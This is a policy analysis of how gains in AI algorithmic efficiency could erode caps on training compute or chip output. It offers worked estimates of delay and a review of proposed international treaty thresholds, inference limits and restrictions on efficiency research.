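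Forethought infers that a hard training cap would work better than people had thought, and that governments would have less need to also restrict research. But past gains may be a poor guide to later ones, because developers could still find methods at today's scale that nobody has looked for. Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning probably depend on scale too, but it is unclear how much, and no one has published a measurement like the one for the Transformer.

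### Replacing experiments with researchers

A laboratory short of chips could hire more researchers to choose its experiments carefully and get more from each one. Economists describe this with an equation for how fast algorithmic efficiency $A$ improves:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\,A^{\phi}\,F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

$K$ is research compute, $L$ is research labour, and $F$ combines them into research effort. The constant $\theta$ sets the overall pace, $\phi$ describes whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder, and $\lambda$ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. How far researchers can replace compute depends on the elasticity of substitution in $F$. If that elasticity is close to 0, extra staff can make up for almost none of the missing compute.

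Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, research compute per employee rose proportionally much more than the relative price fell, which gave an elasticity of 2.58.

They then replaced research compute with the number of experiments a laboratory could run at the size of its largest models. The cost of those experiments rose faster than wages because the models kept growing, but laboratories did not switch to using more staff. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from 0.

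The table shows what these estimates would mean if research compute and staff contributed equally to research effort before a cut. It includes the estimate of 0.89 that Whitfill and Wu got from the raw-compute version when they calculated compute prices differently.

| Elasticity | Research effort left if compute halves | Research effort left if compute falls tenfold | Staff needed to make up for the tenfold cut |
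|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 73% | 46% | 2.5 times as many |
| 0.89 | 70% | 29% | 24 times as many |
| 0 | 50% | 10% | No number would be enough |

The data are not good enough to show which of these estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments in their data therefore never changes, which they say could make the estimate near zero badly wrong. The estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final runs that year suggests that the ratio is also far off. The elasticities would be the same with any constant ratio, but not if the ratio had changed over time. Whitfill and Wu both co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their findings inconclusive.

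How much research could continue also depends on the type of cap. If research depends on how many experiments developers can run at the size of their largest models, a cap on the compute used to train each model would help research, because the largest models would stop growing while developers bought more chips for experiments. A cap on chip output would slow the growth of compute for both training and research. A developer could still run the same number of experiments at the size of its largest models by keeping those models smaller, but it would lose the gains that appear only at larger scales.

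### AI systems that do the research

AI systems could supply some of the missing research labour, but they run on the same scarce chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. They think coding inference is probably still a small part of research spending.

A rough calculation suggests that experiments would run short before AI labour. Generating one token with DeepSeek-V3 takes about $8 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP, so the compute used for a typical 2024 innovation would generate about 1.5 trillion tokens. That is enough for 4,000 agents to write a million tokens each per day for a year. This understates the compute that AI labour needs, because it ignores the text that agents read, chips reach less of their rated speed when generating text than when training,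 and newer models are larger. Still, a laboratory could probably run many AI researchers on the compute used by a few experiments, though the benefit would depend on whether labour can replace experiments.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research labour as supplied by compute, so better algorithms let the same chips do more research. Efficiency gains could therefore speed up further gains under a cap. But by design, the model omits any shortage of compute for experiments, so it cannot show whether a cap would stop this feedback.

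Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this feedback could keep AI capabilities accelerating, with no growth in compute or staff, only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, and say that it is rising. The estimate relies on several assumptions about how laboratories spend their money, so the actual gain may not be below 15%.

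They expect AI systems to help most where software can check a result quickly, as in speeding up inference, and less in designing new architectures. Under a cap, AI systems would therefore be best at work that needs few experiments. But some of that work has a limit. V3's chips ran at 39% of their rated speed in training, so even perfect software could have made them only about 2.6 times as fast. AI systems that could invent new training methods would not face that limit, but would need many more experiments.

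### The cap level that would slow efficiency research

A training cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP per model would hardly restrict efficiency experiments. For each of the 36 innovations, all the published experiments together used less compute than that. Later full-scale tests could exceed the cap, but once every developer is under it, nobody needs to know how a method performs above it. The cap would slow efficiency gains mainly by stopping the growth in compute that makes scale-dependent methods more valuable.

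A cap on chips would directly restrict experiments only if it were set very low. The table shows how long the experiments for a typical 2024 innovation would take at the speed V3's chips reached in training. The last column assumes that failures and larger tests take an additional nine times as much compute, which is a guess.

| H800-class chips in one laboratory | Published experiments only | With failures and larger tests |
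|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 months | 13 years |
| 100 | 5 weeks | 1 year |
| 2,048 | 2 days | 18 days |
| 20,000 | 4 hours | 2 days |

A laboratory with about 100 chips could test only about one such idea a year, so a cap near that level would almost certainly slow efficiency research a great deal. With 20,000 chips, DeepSeek's reported total in 2026, a laboratory could test nearly 200 a year if it used all of them, or about 50 if it used a quarter. It would still get less research done than a rival with more chips. The gap in research would perhaps be much smaller than the gap in chips if researchers' work can substitute for experiments, or almost as large if it cannot. Between these levels, an estimate of how many chips a laboratory needs to avoid a severe slowdown could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because nobody knows how much compute researchers would need if they had to economise.

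Better evidence would have to come from inside the laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. This would measure the elasticity directly, but it would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

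## A worked estimate of how much a cap still slows progress

Nobody knows how fast algorithmic efficiency would improve under a cap, but some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the answer. If physical compute grows by a factor of $p$ each year and efficiency by a factor of $a$, effective compute grows by a factor of $p \times a$. The number of years it takes to rise a thousandfold is

$$T = \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln p + \ln a}$$

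In the starting case, $p$ is 5 and $a$ is 3, so effective compute grows 15-fold a year and reaches a thousand times its starting level in just over two and a half years.

Both numbers are assumptions, though recent data support them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four- to sixfold. Most estimates of efficiency growth at leading American developers fall between about three- and sixfold a year. A newer estimate, from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), is 3.5-fold, with an interval of about 2- to 37-fold.

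Fivefold annual growth in compute may not last even without a cap. It depends partly on longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. It also depends on a few companies using a growing share of the world's chips. If growth in physical compute slowed to threefold a year, the thousandfold rise would take 3.1 years without a cap, and a cap would then slow progress less.

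### Freezing the compute of the largest training run

A training cap at the level of today's largest run sets $p$ to 1, which leaves efficiency as the only source of growth. If efficiency still triples every year, the thousandfold rise takes 6.3 years, a delay of 3.7 years. If scarcity pushes developers to improve efficiency sixfold a year, it takes 3.9 years. If the cap slows research and efficiency only doubles each year, it takes 10 years. Efficiency would have to grow 15-fold a year to avoid any delay.

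The twofold case is close to Forethought's estimate that efficiency would have doubled every 13 months if compute had not grown. The sixfold case is more speculative. Ho and colleagues estimated that rate for leading models during a period when compute was growing quickly. No developer short of chips has shown that scarcity can raise the rate that far, and Moonshot claimed only a 2.5-fold gain in the year between K2 and K3.

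The offset share is the part of the delay that extra efficiency wins back. If $T_0$ is the time without a cap, $T_1$ the time with a cap and ordinary efficiency growth, and $T_2$ the time with a cap and efficiency growth as the cap changes it, then

$$\text{offset share} = \frac{T_1 - T_2}{T_1 - T_0}$$

In the sixfold case, developers recover 2.4 of the 3.7 lost years, an offset share of 65%. In the twofold case the share is −98%, because slower research roughly doubles the delay. A share of 100% would mean the cap had no effect on the date.

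The first increases in yearly efficiency growth recover the most time. Raising it from 3-fold to about 4.8-fold would recover half the delay, while going from 6-fold to 15-fold would recover only the last 1.3 years. The case against caps therefore doesn't require scarcity to make up for all the missing compute, since a moderate, lasting increase in the rate would remove much of the delay.

Efficiency gains that would have happened anyway don't count towards the offset share, but they do make a cap weaker. Suppose efficiency grows sixfold a year with or without a cap. The offset share is then zero, because the cap hasn't caused any of the gains. But the thousandfold rise takes 2.0 years without the cap and 3.9 with it, so the delay is only 1.8 years. A government choosing a cap needs to know both how fast efficiency ordinarily grows and how it responds to scarcity, and the estimates of both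 are poor.

### A cap on chip output lets the stock keep growing

How fast the world's stock of chips grows under such a cap depends on its current size relative to a year's output. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the combined computing power of all AI chips sold to date roughly tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million of Nvidia's H100s. That means about two-thirds of the stock was made that year, so it equals about 1.5 years' output. Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates give a similar ratio, about 1.4, for the year to September 2025.

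Suppose that a cap holds output at that year's level. The stock then rises from 1.5 years' output to 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, growing by 67%, 40% and 29%. Growth could be much faster if the cap were set at the pace of the latest quarter instead of the past year's total, because sales rise during each year and the cap would allow more chips. By the same sales estimates, the stock in September 2025 was only about 1.1 years' output at that quarter's pace.

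A cap on the number of chips would also allow newer chips to perform better. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that performance per chip in the leading AI supercomputers rose 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. The last column assumes that all new chips keep improving at that rate.

| Growth in the stock's computing power | Total FLOP/s of new chips held at last year's level | Total FLOP/s held at the latest quarter's pace | Number of new chips held at last year's level |
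|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 67% | 91% | 107% |
| Second year | 40% | 48% | 83% |
| Third year | 29% | 32% | 72% |

A cap on chip numbers would allow the stock of computing power to double in its first year and keep growing by more than 60% a year. It would be much looser than a cap on total FLOP/s unless it also limited each chip's performance.

These figures leave out chip retirements. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that chips generally last several years but that the exact lifespan is controversial. If every chip lasted five years, the stock under a cap on FLOP/s would level off after about four years. It would then equal five years' output, or 3.3 times its starting size. If chips lasted seven years, it would level off at 4.7 times its starting size.

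If the largest training run always uses the same share of the chip stock, the thousandfold rise takes 5.0 years under this cap when efficiency triples each year, compared with 6.3 years when training compute is frozen. If chips last only five years, the rise under the cap takes about three months longer. Chip life matters more if efficiency only doubles each year, because developers need the chips for longer. In that case, a five-year chip life lengthens the rise from 7.4 years to 8.2.

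### Putting more of the chips into one run

Developers could also enlarge their biggest run by taking chips from other work. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. If its chips ran at the speed DeepSeek-V3's reached in training, it could perform about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP in nine months. That is about 27 times the $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of. One company could in theory keep its largest run growing fivefold a year for about two years without new chips, but it would have to stop nearly everything else at the site. Some companies may already have trained larger models than Grok 4 without saying so, so the gap may be smaller.

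A smaller shift is more plausible. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's spending on research and development compute, compared with 9.6% of OpenAI's. If OpenAI matched MiniMax's share, its final runs could use about 2.4 times as much compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. Moving two-thirds of the inference chips to research would multiply research compute by about 1.7. Together, the two changes would give final runs about four times as much compute.

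If a company gives final training runs a fourfold larger share of its computing power and efficiency triples each year, the thousandfold rise takes 3.9 years under a cap on chip output, about 16 months longer than without one. But the company would lose much of its income from users. It would also have a smaller share left for experiments, which would make rapid efficiency gains less likely.

The same shift already accounts for part of the fivefold growth in training compute without a cap. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, two companies start with a 20% share, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples. Their share would reach about 80% within five years. The cap's effect on the largest runs may therefore be small at first and grow as the companies run out of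 chips to move.

### Adding longer answers

By Ord's rule of thumb, using ten times as much compute per answer is equivalent to using five times as much training compute. If developers under a training cap take this gain once, the thousandfold rise takes 4.8 years instead of 6.3, assuming training compute is frozen and efficiency triples each year.

Developers without a cap can use longer answers too, and the same gain brings their date forward by about seven months, to 2.0 years. The cap's delay therefore shrinks from 3.7 years to 2.9. If developers could use 100 times more compute per answer, a gain equivalent to 25 times more training compute, the delay would be 2.0 years. Today's models already reason at length, so the starting point includes some of this gain and the true reduction in delay is probably smaller.

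Under a cap on chip output, generating longer answers uses chips that could otherwise train models. The scenarios below therefore include the fivefold gain only under the training cap.

| Scenario | No cap, efficiency ×3 a year | Cap, efficiency ×2 | Cap, efficiency ×3 | Cap, efficiency ×6 | Offset share at ×2 | Offset share at ×6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute frozen | 2.6 years | 10.0 | 6.3 | 3.9 | −98% | 65% |
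| Training compute frozen, with a fivefold gain from longer answers | 2.0 years | 7.6 | 4.8 | 3.0 | −98% | 65% |
| Chip output capped by FLOP/s, largest run's share unchanged | 2.6 years | 7.4 | 5.0 | 3.2 | −101% | 72% |
| Chip output capped by FLOP/s, largest run's share four times larger | 2.6 years | 5.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 | −140% | 102% |

The most favourable combination for developers, in the bottom row, fully offsets the cap, but that result depends on the target. For a millionfold rise in effective compute, the same developers would need 6.0 years with the cap and 5.1 without it, and the offset share would fall to 79%. The share falls because developers can move chips into the largest run only once, and the chip stock grows more slowly each year.

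The estimate depends most on how fast efficiency improves under the cap. With training compute frozen, changing that rate from twofold to sixfold a year moves the date by about six years. The fivefold gain from longer answers moves it by a year and a half. Capping chip output instead of freezing training compute moves it by 1.3 years, and the fourfold larger share moves it by another 1.1. The cap's designers can choose what it counts and how high to set it, but they can't control how quickly researchers find better methods.

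### Two models that give very different answers

These scenarios assume a rate of efficiency growth. Whitfill and colleagues instead calculate it from the compute available for experiments. In their main model, long-run growth in algorithmic efficiency is proportional to growth in that compute, so halving compute growth also halves efficiency growth. When they add human researchers as a second input and assume their number keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows progress by about 45% instead of 50%.

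Their model implies much slower progress under a complete freeze. If staff kept growing at that rate but compute for experiments stopped growing, efficiency would eventually improve only about 1.35-fold a year, and a thousandfold rise would take about 23 years. This takes the model well outside the data behind it, because they studied a slowdown, not a freeze. A training cap would also leave compute for experiments free to grow. But by this estimate, efficiency growth could fall well below twofold a year if chips for experiments ran short as well.

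The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying restraint in AI development, suggests that a cap on chips would still slow progress. In the model, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, and more capable AI makes research faster. With the same compute, systems that surpass human scientists in every field do research ten times as fast as the automated programmers at the start of the period. If compute doubles every six months, AI advances from those automated programmers to those systems in about 18 months. If research compute stayed frozen at its starting level, the same advance would take about 31 months.

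The two models differ mainly in their assumptions about what determines the speed of research. Whitfill and colleagues assume that a shortage of compute for experiments limits research, and say this rules out a runaway loop in which AI improves itself without more chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that better AI keeps making research faster, so holding compute constant delays progress by only about a year. If that assumption is right, progress could be faster than even the sixfold scenario implies.

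### From effective compute to capability

A thousandfold rise in effective compute is not a thousandfold rise in what AI can do. Whitfill and colleagues measure capability by time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. The research organisation METR found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. By comparing models of different sizes in Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, which share training methods, they estimated that it rises with effective compute $E$ as

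$$\text{time horizon} \propto E^{0.454}$$

A thousandfold rise in effective compute would therefore make the longest task a model can manage about 23 times longer. In the starting case, this time horizon would double every seven months. That matches METR's record, partly because Whitfill and colleagues used the record to estimate efficiency. If training compute were frozen and efficiency tripled each year, the time horizon would double about every 17 months.

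The relationship may not hold for larger models. The measured gains flattened somewhat at the largest sizes, though less after a correction for models trained on too little text. In a version of the forecast that allows for diminishing returns, a slowdown in compute delays later milestones much more. For example, under OpenAI's spending projections, agents that succeed at week-long tasks half the time would arrive two years later in the main model and seven years later with diminishing returns.

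Efficiency gains might also come early and then run out, as Hicks expected of unused techniques. Suppose developers improve efficiency sixfold a year for the first two years of a training cap, then only twofold a year once the easy savings are gone. After two years they would be four times ahead of a steady threefold rate, but they would take 6.8 years to reach the thousandfold rise, half a year longer than at the steady rate. An offset share measured in the first two years would therefore understate the cap's eventual effect.

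## Proposed international limits and how they treat efficiency gains

How much delay a cap causes depends partly on whether governments tighten it later. People who have drafted international limits on AI expect developers to need less compute each year to reach the same capability. They propose lowering the limit over time, adding rules that don't depend on training compute, or restricting research that makes AI more efficient.

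### Three proposals and their thresholds

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single international facility with a monopoly on training the most advanced AI. Member countries would ban large training runs anywhere else and require cloud-computing companies, which rent chips to most AI developers, to block such runs.

Aguirre (2025) argued in the essay *Keep the Future Human* for caps on both training and running AI systems, to stop them from becoming too powerful or operating too fast. He heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. His figures are in the chapter *How to not build AGI*.

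*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written for MIRI. The United States and China would lead a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every kind of thinking, until developers could build it safely, which could take decades. Companies could keep running existing models, but any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored data centre.

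| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Oversight of training runs above | Limit on running models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues, 2023 | $10^{24}$ FLOP, outside the shared facility | A lower threshold, with no figure | None |
| Keep the Future Human, March 2025 | $10^{27}$ FLOP | $10^{25}$ FLOP | $10^{20}$ FLOP/s per system |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | $10^{24}$ FLOP, or $10^{23}$ for post-training older models | $10^{22}$ FLOP | None for existing models |

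DeepSeek-V3's training run, at about $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, would break the two lower bans. Aguirre's limit is about twice Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. Scher and colleagues set theirs below the training compute of the leading models of 2025, partly to leave room for better algorithms. If efficiency triples every year, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP will achieve in a little over six years what a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP achieves now.

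The proposed counting rules already cover some of the methods developers use to save compute. The draft treaty counts 8-bit operations in full, so training in 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek does, would make a run faster but would not allow a larger one. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* counts the compute used to train the larger model toward the total of any model distilled from it. A small Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 would therefore carry R1's training compute as well as its own. Inspectors would have to know which model supplied the training data, and Anthropic's dispute with Chinese laboratories over distillation shows how hard that can be to establish.

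The draft treaty also includes an optional cap on chip output. The United States and China could limit yearly production to what the world needs to replace old chips and expand modestly, so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

### Lowering the cap

The simplest response to better algorithms is to lower the limit. To hold the permitted capability steady, a cap that starts at $C_0$ would have to fall after $t$ years to

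$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{a^t}$$

where $a$ is the yearly gain in efficiency. Hausenloy and colleagues say that the threshold should fall over time, and Keep the Future Human would let an international agency lower it, or raise it if that became safe. Neither proposal sets a timetable.

Scher and colleagues describe a procedure in which the head of the treaty's technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either country could therefore block a lower cap, and the one whose companies were doing better under the old cap would have a reason to.

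A timetable in the treaty would avoid these vetoes, but governments would have to guess how fast efficiency would improve. If the cap fell threefold a year and efficiency improved sixfold, the effective compute of the largest legal run would still double each year. If efficiency only doubled, the permitted effective compute would fall by a third each year, which the cap's supporters might not have intended. Past rates of improvement may also be a poor guide, because some efficiency gains shrink as training runs get smaller.

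A falling cap would eventually restrict ordinary work. If it fell threefold a year, a ban that started at $10^{24}$ FLOP would reach $10^{22}$ in just over four years, and 16 H100s can do a run of that size in about a week. The draft treaty would allow exemptions for activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but checking them would take more inspectors as the cap fell. Lowering the cap also wouldn't affect models that have already been trained. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025, many of which anyone can download. They therefore propose a separate limit on post-training, which would also have to fall as post-training methods improved.

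### Limits based on tested capability

A rule about what a model can do would not weaken as compute became more productive. *Keep the Future Human* proposes such rules for systems below its compute cap, based on whether a system is autonomous, general and as good as human experts at its best tasks. A developer whose system had two of these properties would have to register before training and make a case for the system's safety before release. A developer aiming for all three would need approval of its safety plan before training. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is expert but narrow, so training it would need no permission.

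Scher and colleagues would prefer to regulate capability, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. Testing the finished model may be too late, because someone could copy it before inspectors arrive. Scher and Thiergart (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They think an ideal agreement might require international approval of the evidence that a model is safe, but use training compute as a stand-in because the science of AI safety is too undeveloped.

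Capability tests could still help governments adjust a compute cap. Under the draft treaty, developers would have to hand over, on request, copies of models trained with between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP. If each year's models in that range were better than the last, inspectors would know that efficiency was improving despite the agreement.

### Capping inference

Aguirre's cap on running models addresses part of the gap that a training cap leaves. An H100 performs about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, so his speed limit of $10^{20}$ FLOP/s is the rated speed of about 100,000 H100s. He also counts both the compute used to produce an output and the training compute behind it towards the $10^{27}$ FLOP total. A system running at the speed limit would use up that total in $10^7$ seconds, a little under four months.

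Limits this high would stop a very large system from running at enormous speed for months but would hardly affect reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3 needs about $8 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP for a 1,000-token answer. An answer that took 10,000 times as much, as in Ord's example, would need $8 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, and a system at the speed limit could produce more than 100 such answers a second. A cap low enough to prevent this would also restrict ordinary services with many users, unless regulators could tell one person's long task from thousands of people's short ones.

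A speed limit becomes less effective as inference becomes more efficient, just as a training cap does as training becomes more efficient. For example, the saving DeepSeek estimates for V4-Pro on very long texts would let a system at the limit write almost four times as many tokens.

Scher and colleagues leave inference on existing models uncapped but want to make sure that chips reserved for it cannot train new ones. One way is to slow the links between chips, because training moves far more data between them than inference does. The H800's links were slowed mildly, and DeepSeek worked around much of this limit. A treaty could require much slower links than the H800's, but research on training with less communication would weaken this safeguard too, and the draft treaty restricts such research.

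### Restricting research on efficiency

Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps in efficiency as well as the steady trend. They cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at once. Governments might have little warning of another such jump.

Their draft treaty would therefore restrict research that greatly reduces the compute needed to develop general-purpose AI or that makes it easier to train a model across scattered clusters. It would also restrict research on more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them. Governments would monitor some of this work and ban the rest, including funding, teaching or publishing it. Any training run above $10^{22}$ FLOP could use only methods on an approved list. The draft defines methods to include optimizers and ways of dividing a model among chips, so developers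 could not use Muon or DualPipe in such a run until they were on the list.

The most obvious difficulty is enforcement, because researchers can work out ideas almost anywhere, whereas few companies make chips and the chips are expensive. Scher and colleagues propose that governments interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to the leading models. That group is small enough to monitor, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary hardware could develop an alternative to today's methods unnoticed. Governments also could not rely on a chip shortage to stop the research, since many past innovations took little compute, according to Barnett's earlier estimate.

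*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments may not let foreign inspectors into classified research programmes. If AI systems could do the research themselves, watching human researchers would achieve much less.

A research ban would also limit scientific freedom. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea". Their main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen produces it. American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. Nuclear weapons research was also done mostly by governments, whereas thousands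 of people in companies and universities publish on AI efficiency.

The ban could also restrict useful work. The draft exempts research on particular applications, such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis, but those fields use general methods. An optimizer that halves the compute needed to train a chatbot may do the same for a medical model. It is also unclear whether the ban would cover methods that only reduce the compute needed to answer users, such as DeepSeek's latent attention. The treaty text refers to the compute needed to develop AI, while the commentary also mentions algorithms used in inference. If the ban covered inference, users would lose the savings from methods that do little to help anyone train a more capable model.

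Hausenloy and colleagues would limit only what their proposed facility shares. Its researchers might learn to reach the same capability with smaller models, and applying those methods to the largest models could make them much more powerful, so the facility would vet research before sharing it. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that concentrating and suppressing research could slow safety work, which would probably go faster with many groups trying different approaches.

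### Dangerous models trained on small clusters

Barnett, who works at MIRI and helped to write the draft treaty, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Two of the problems he describes come from efficiency gains, which may let a run below the legal limit train a dangerous model and let a cluster too small for inspectors to monitor carry out such a run. He counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, greatly help someone develop a model that could, or be modified to do either.

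At first, 16 H100s would pose little threat. Scher and colleagues calculate that the chips would need about two years to perform $10^{24}$ FLOP, assuming 8-bit training at half their rated speed. The table extends that calculation using three of the efficiency growth rates from earlier estimates. Its last column shows when one H100 could match, in four months, a run that now takes $10^{27}$ FLOP, which is Aguirre's limit.

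| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for 16 H100s to match today's $10^{24}$-FLOP run, one year from now | The same, two years from now | Years until one H100 could match today's $10^{27}$-FLOP run in four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8 months | 12 weeks | 10.5 |
| 6-fold | 4 months | 3 weeks | 6.4 |
| 16-fold | 6.5 weeks | 3 days | 4.2 |

Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters. If efficiency tripled each year, they would have to monitor even single H100s after about two and a half years to keep the same margin. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and they consider monitoring those computers morally undesirable even if it is possible. Barnett thinks that controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible once a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model.

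These dates are probably too early for a world under a strict cap. The rates come from years when the leading training runs were growing quickly, and the 16-fold rate comes from developers who were catching up. Memory would also be a constraint. The draft treaty allows an unmonitored cluster 1,280 GB of fast memory, and DeepSeek-V3's parameters alone need about 1,340 GB in 16-bit form, although a smaller model trained on more text could fit.

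The trend could still go a long way before reaching a physical limit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about $10^{24}$ FLOP, which is also the draft treaty's limit for one training run. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a cap at that level would not rule out human-level AI if software ever learned as efficiently as a brain.

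Barnett argues that governments should stop dangerous models from being trained, because it would be much harder to control who runs them afterwards. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and no country can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. He thinks further algorithmic progress would be almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a published method.

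His recommendations for now are fairly modest. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip-making in few places and develop ways to monitor how companies use their chips. But he thinks a ban on training would probably need some limits on research to last more than a few months. That estimate seems too short at the historical rate, because efficiency that triples every year improves by only about a third in three months, which a cap with a reasonable margin could allow for. At 60-fold a year, the top of the range he cites, efficiency would improve almost threefold in that time.

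### Preventing a capability or slowing progress

The arguments for these responses mostly concern the ordinary pace of efficiency gains. Whether any extra gains caused by a cap would defeat it depends on what governments want the cap to do.

On one reading, a cap exists to keep a dangerous capability out of everyone's reach. Scher and colleagues take this view because they believe superintelligence would threaten everyone, no matter who built it. Extra efficiency then defeats the cap as soon as a legal or hidden training run can produce the forbidden capability. It also brings that capability within reach of more people. If efficiency triples each year and rental prices stay constant, matching V3's $5.6 million final run would cost about $200,000 three years later. A training cap does not stop this spread, and it keeps the richest developers from pulling ahead while others catch up.

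On the other reading, a cap is meant only to slow progress, and losing some of its effect to efficiency gains is acceptable. Keep the Future Human recognises that advances in algorithms may make the caps less relevant, but argues that the plan would still provide "valuable time". In the starting case of the worked estimate, a cap that efficiency gains gradually weaken still delays progress by 3.7 years. Some of the gains would also benefit ordinary users, who would get cheaper answers and could give models longer documents. But the same savings let developers use more compute per answer, so users can't have all of the benefit without some increase in capability.

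The second reading fits a government whose main goal is delay, because a weakened cap can still provide some of it.

The first reading fits a government that wants few actors to have a given capability, since every efficiency gain works against that goal. Limits on chip sales and monitoring of data centres serve that goal better than a cap on the size of training runs, but they too become less effective as the cluster needed for that capability shrinks.

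Whether efficiency gains would defeat a cap meant to give researchers time for safety work depends on how much time they need. Scher and colleagues say that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but might not be enough. If five years is enough, a cap that efficiency gains slowly erode could provide most of the benefit, unless a sudden jump in efficiency cut the pause short. If the work takes decades, a fixed cap would probably fail before researchers finished, and governments would have to keep lowering it or restrict efficiency research as well.
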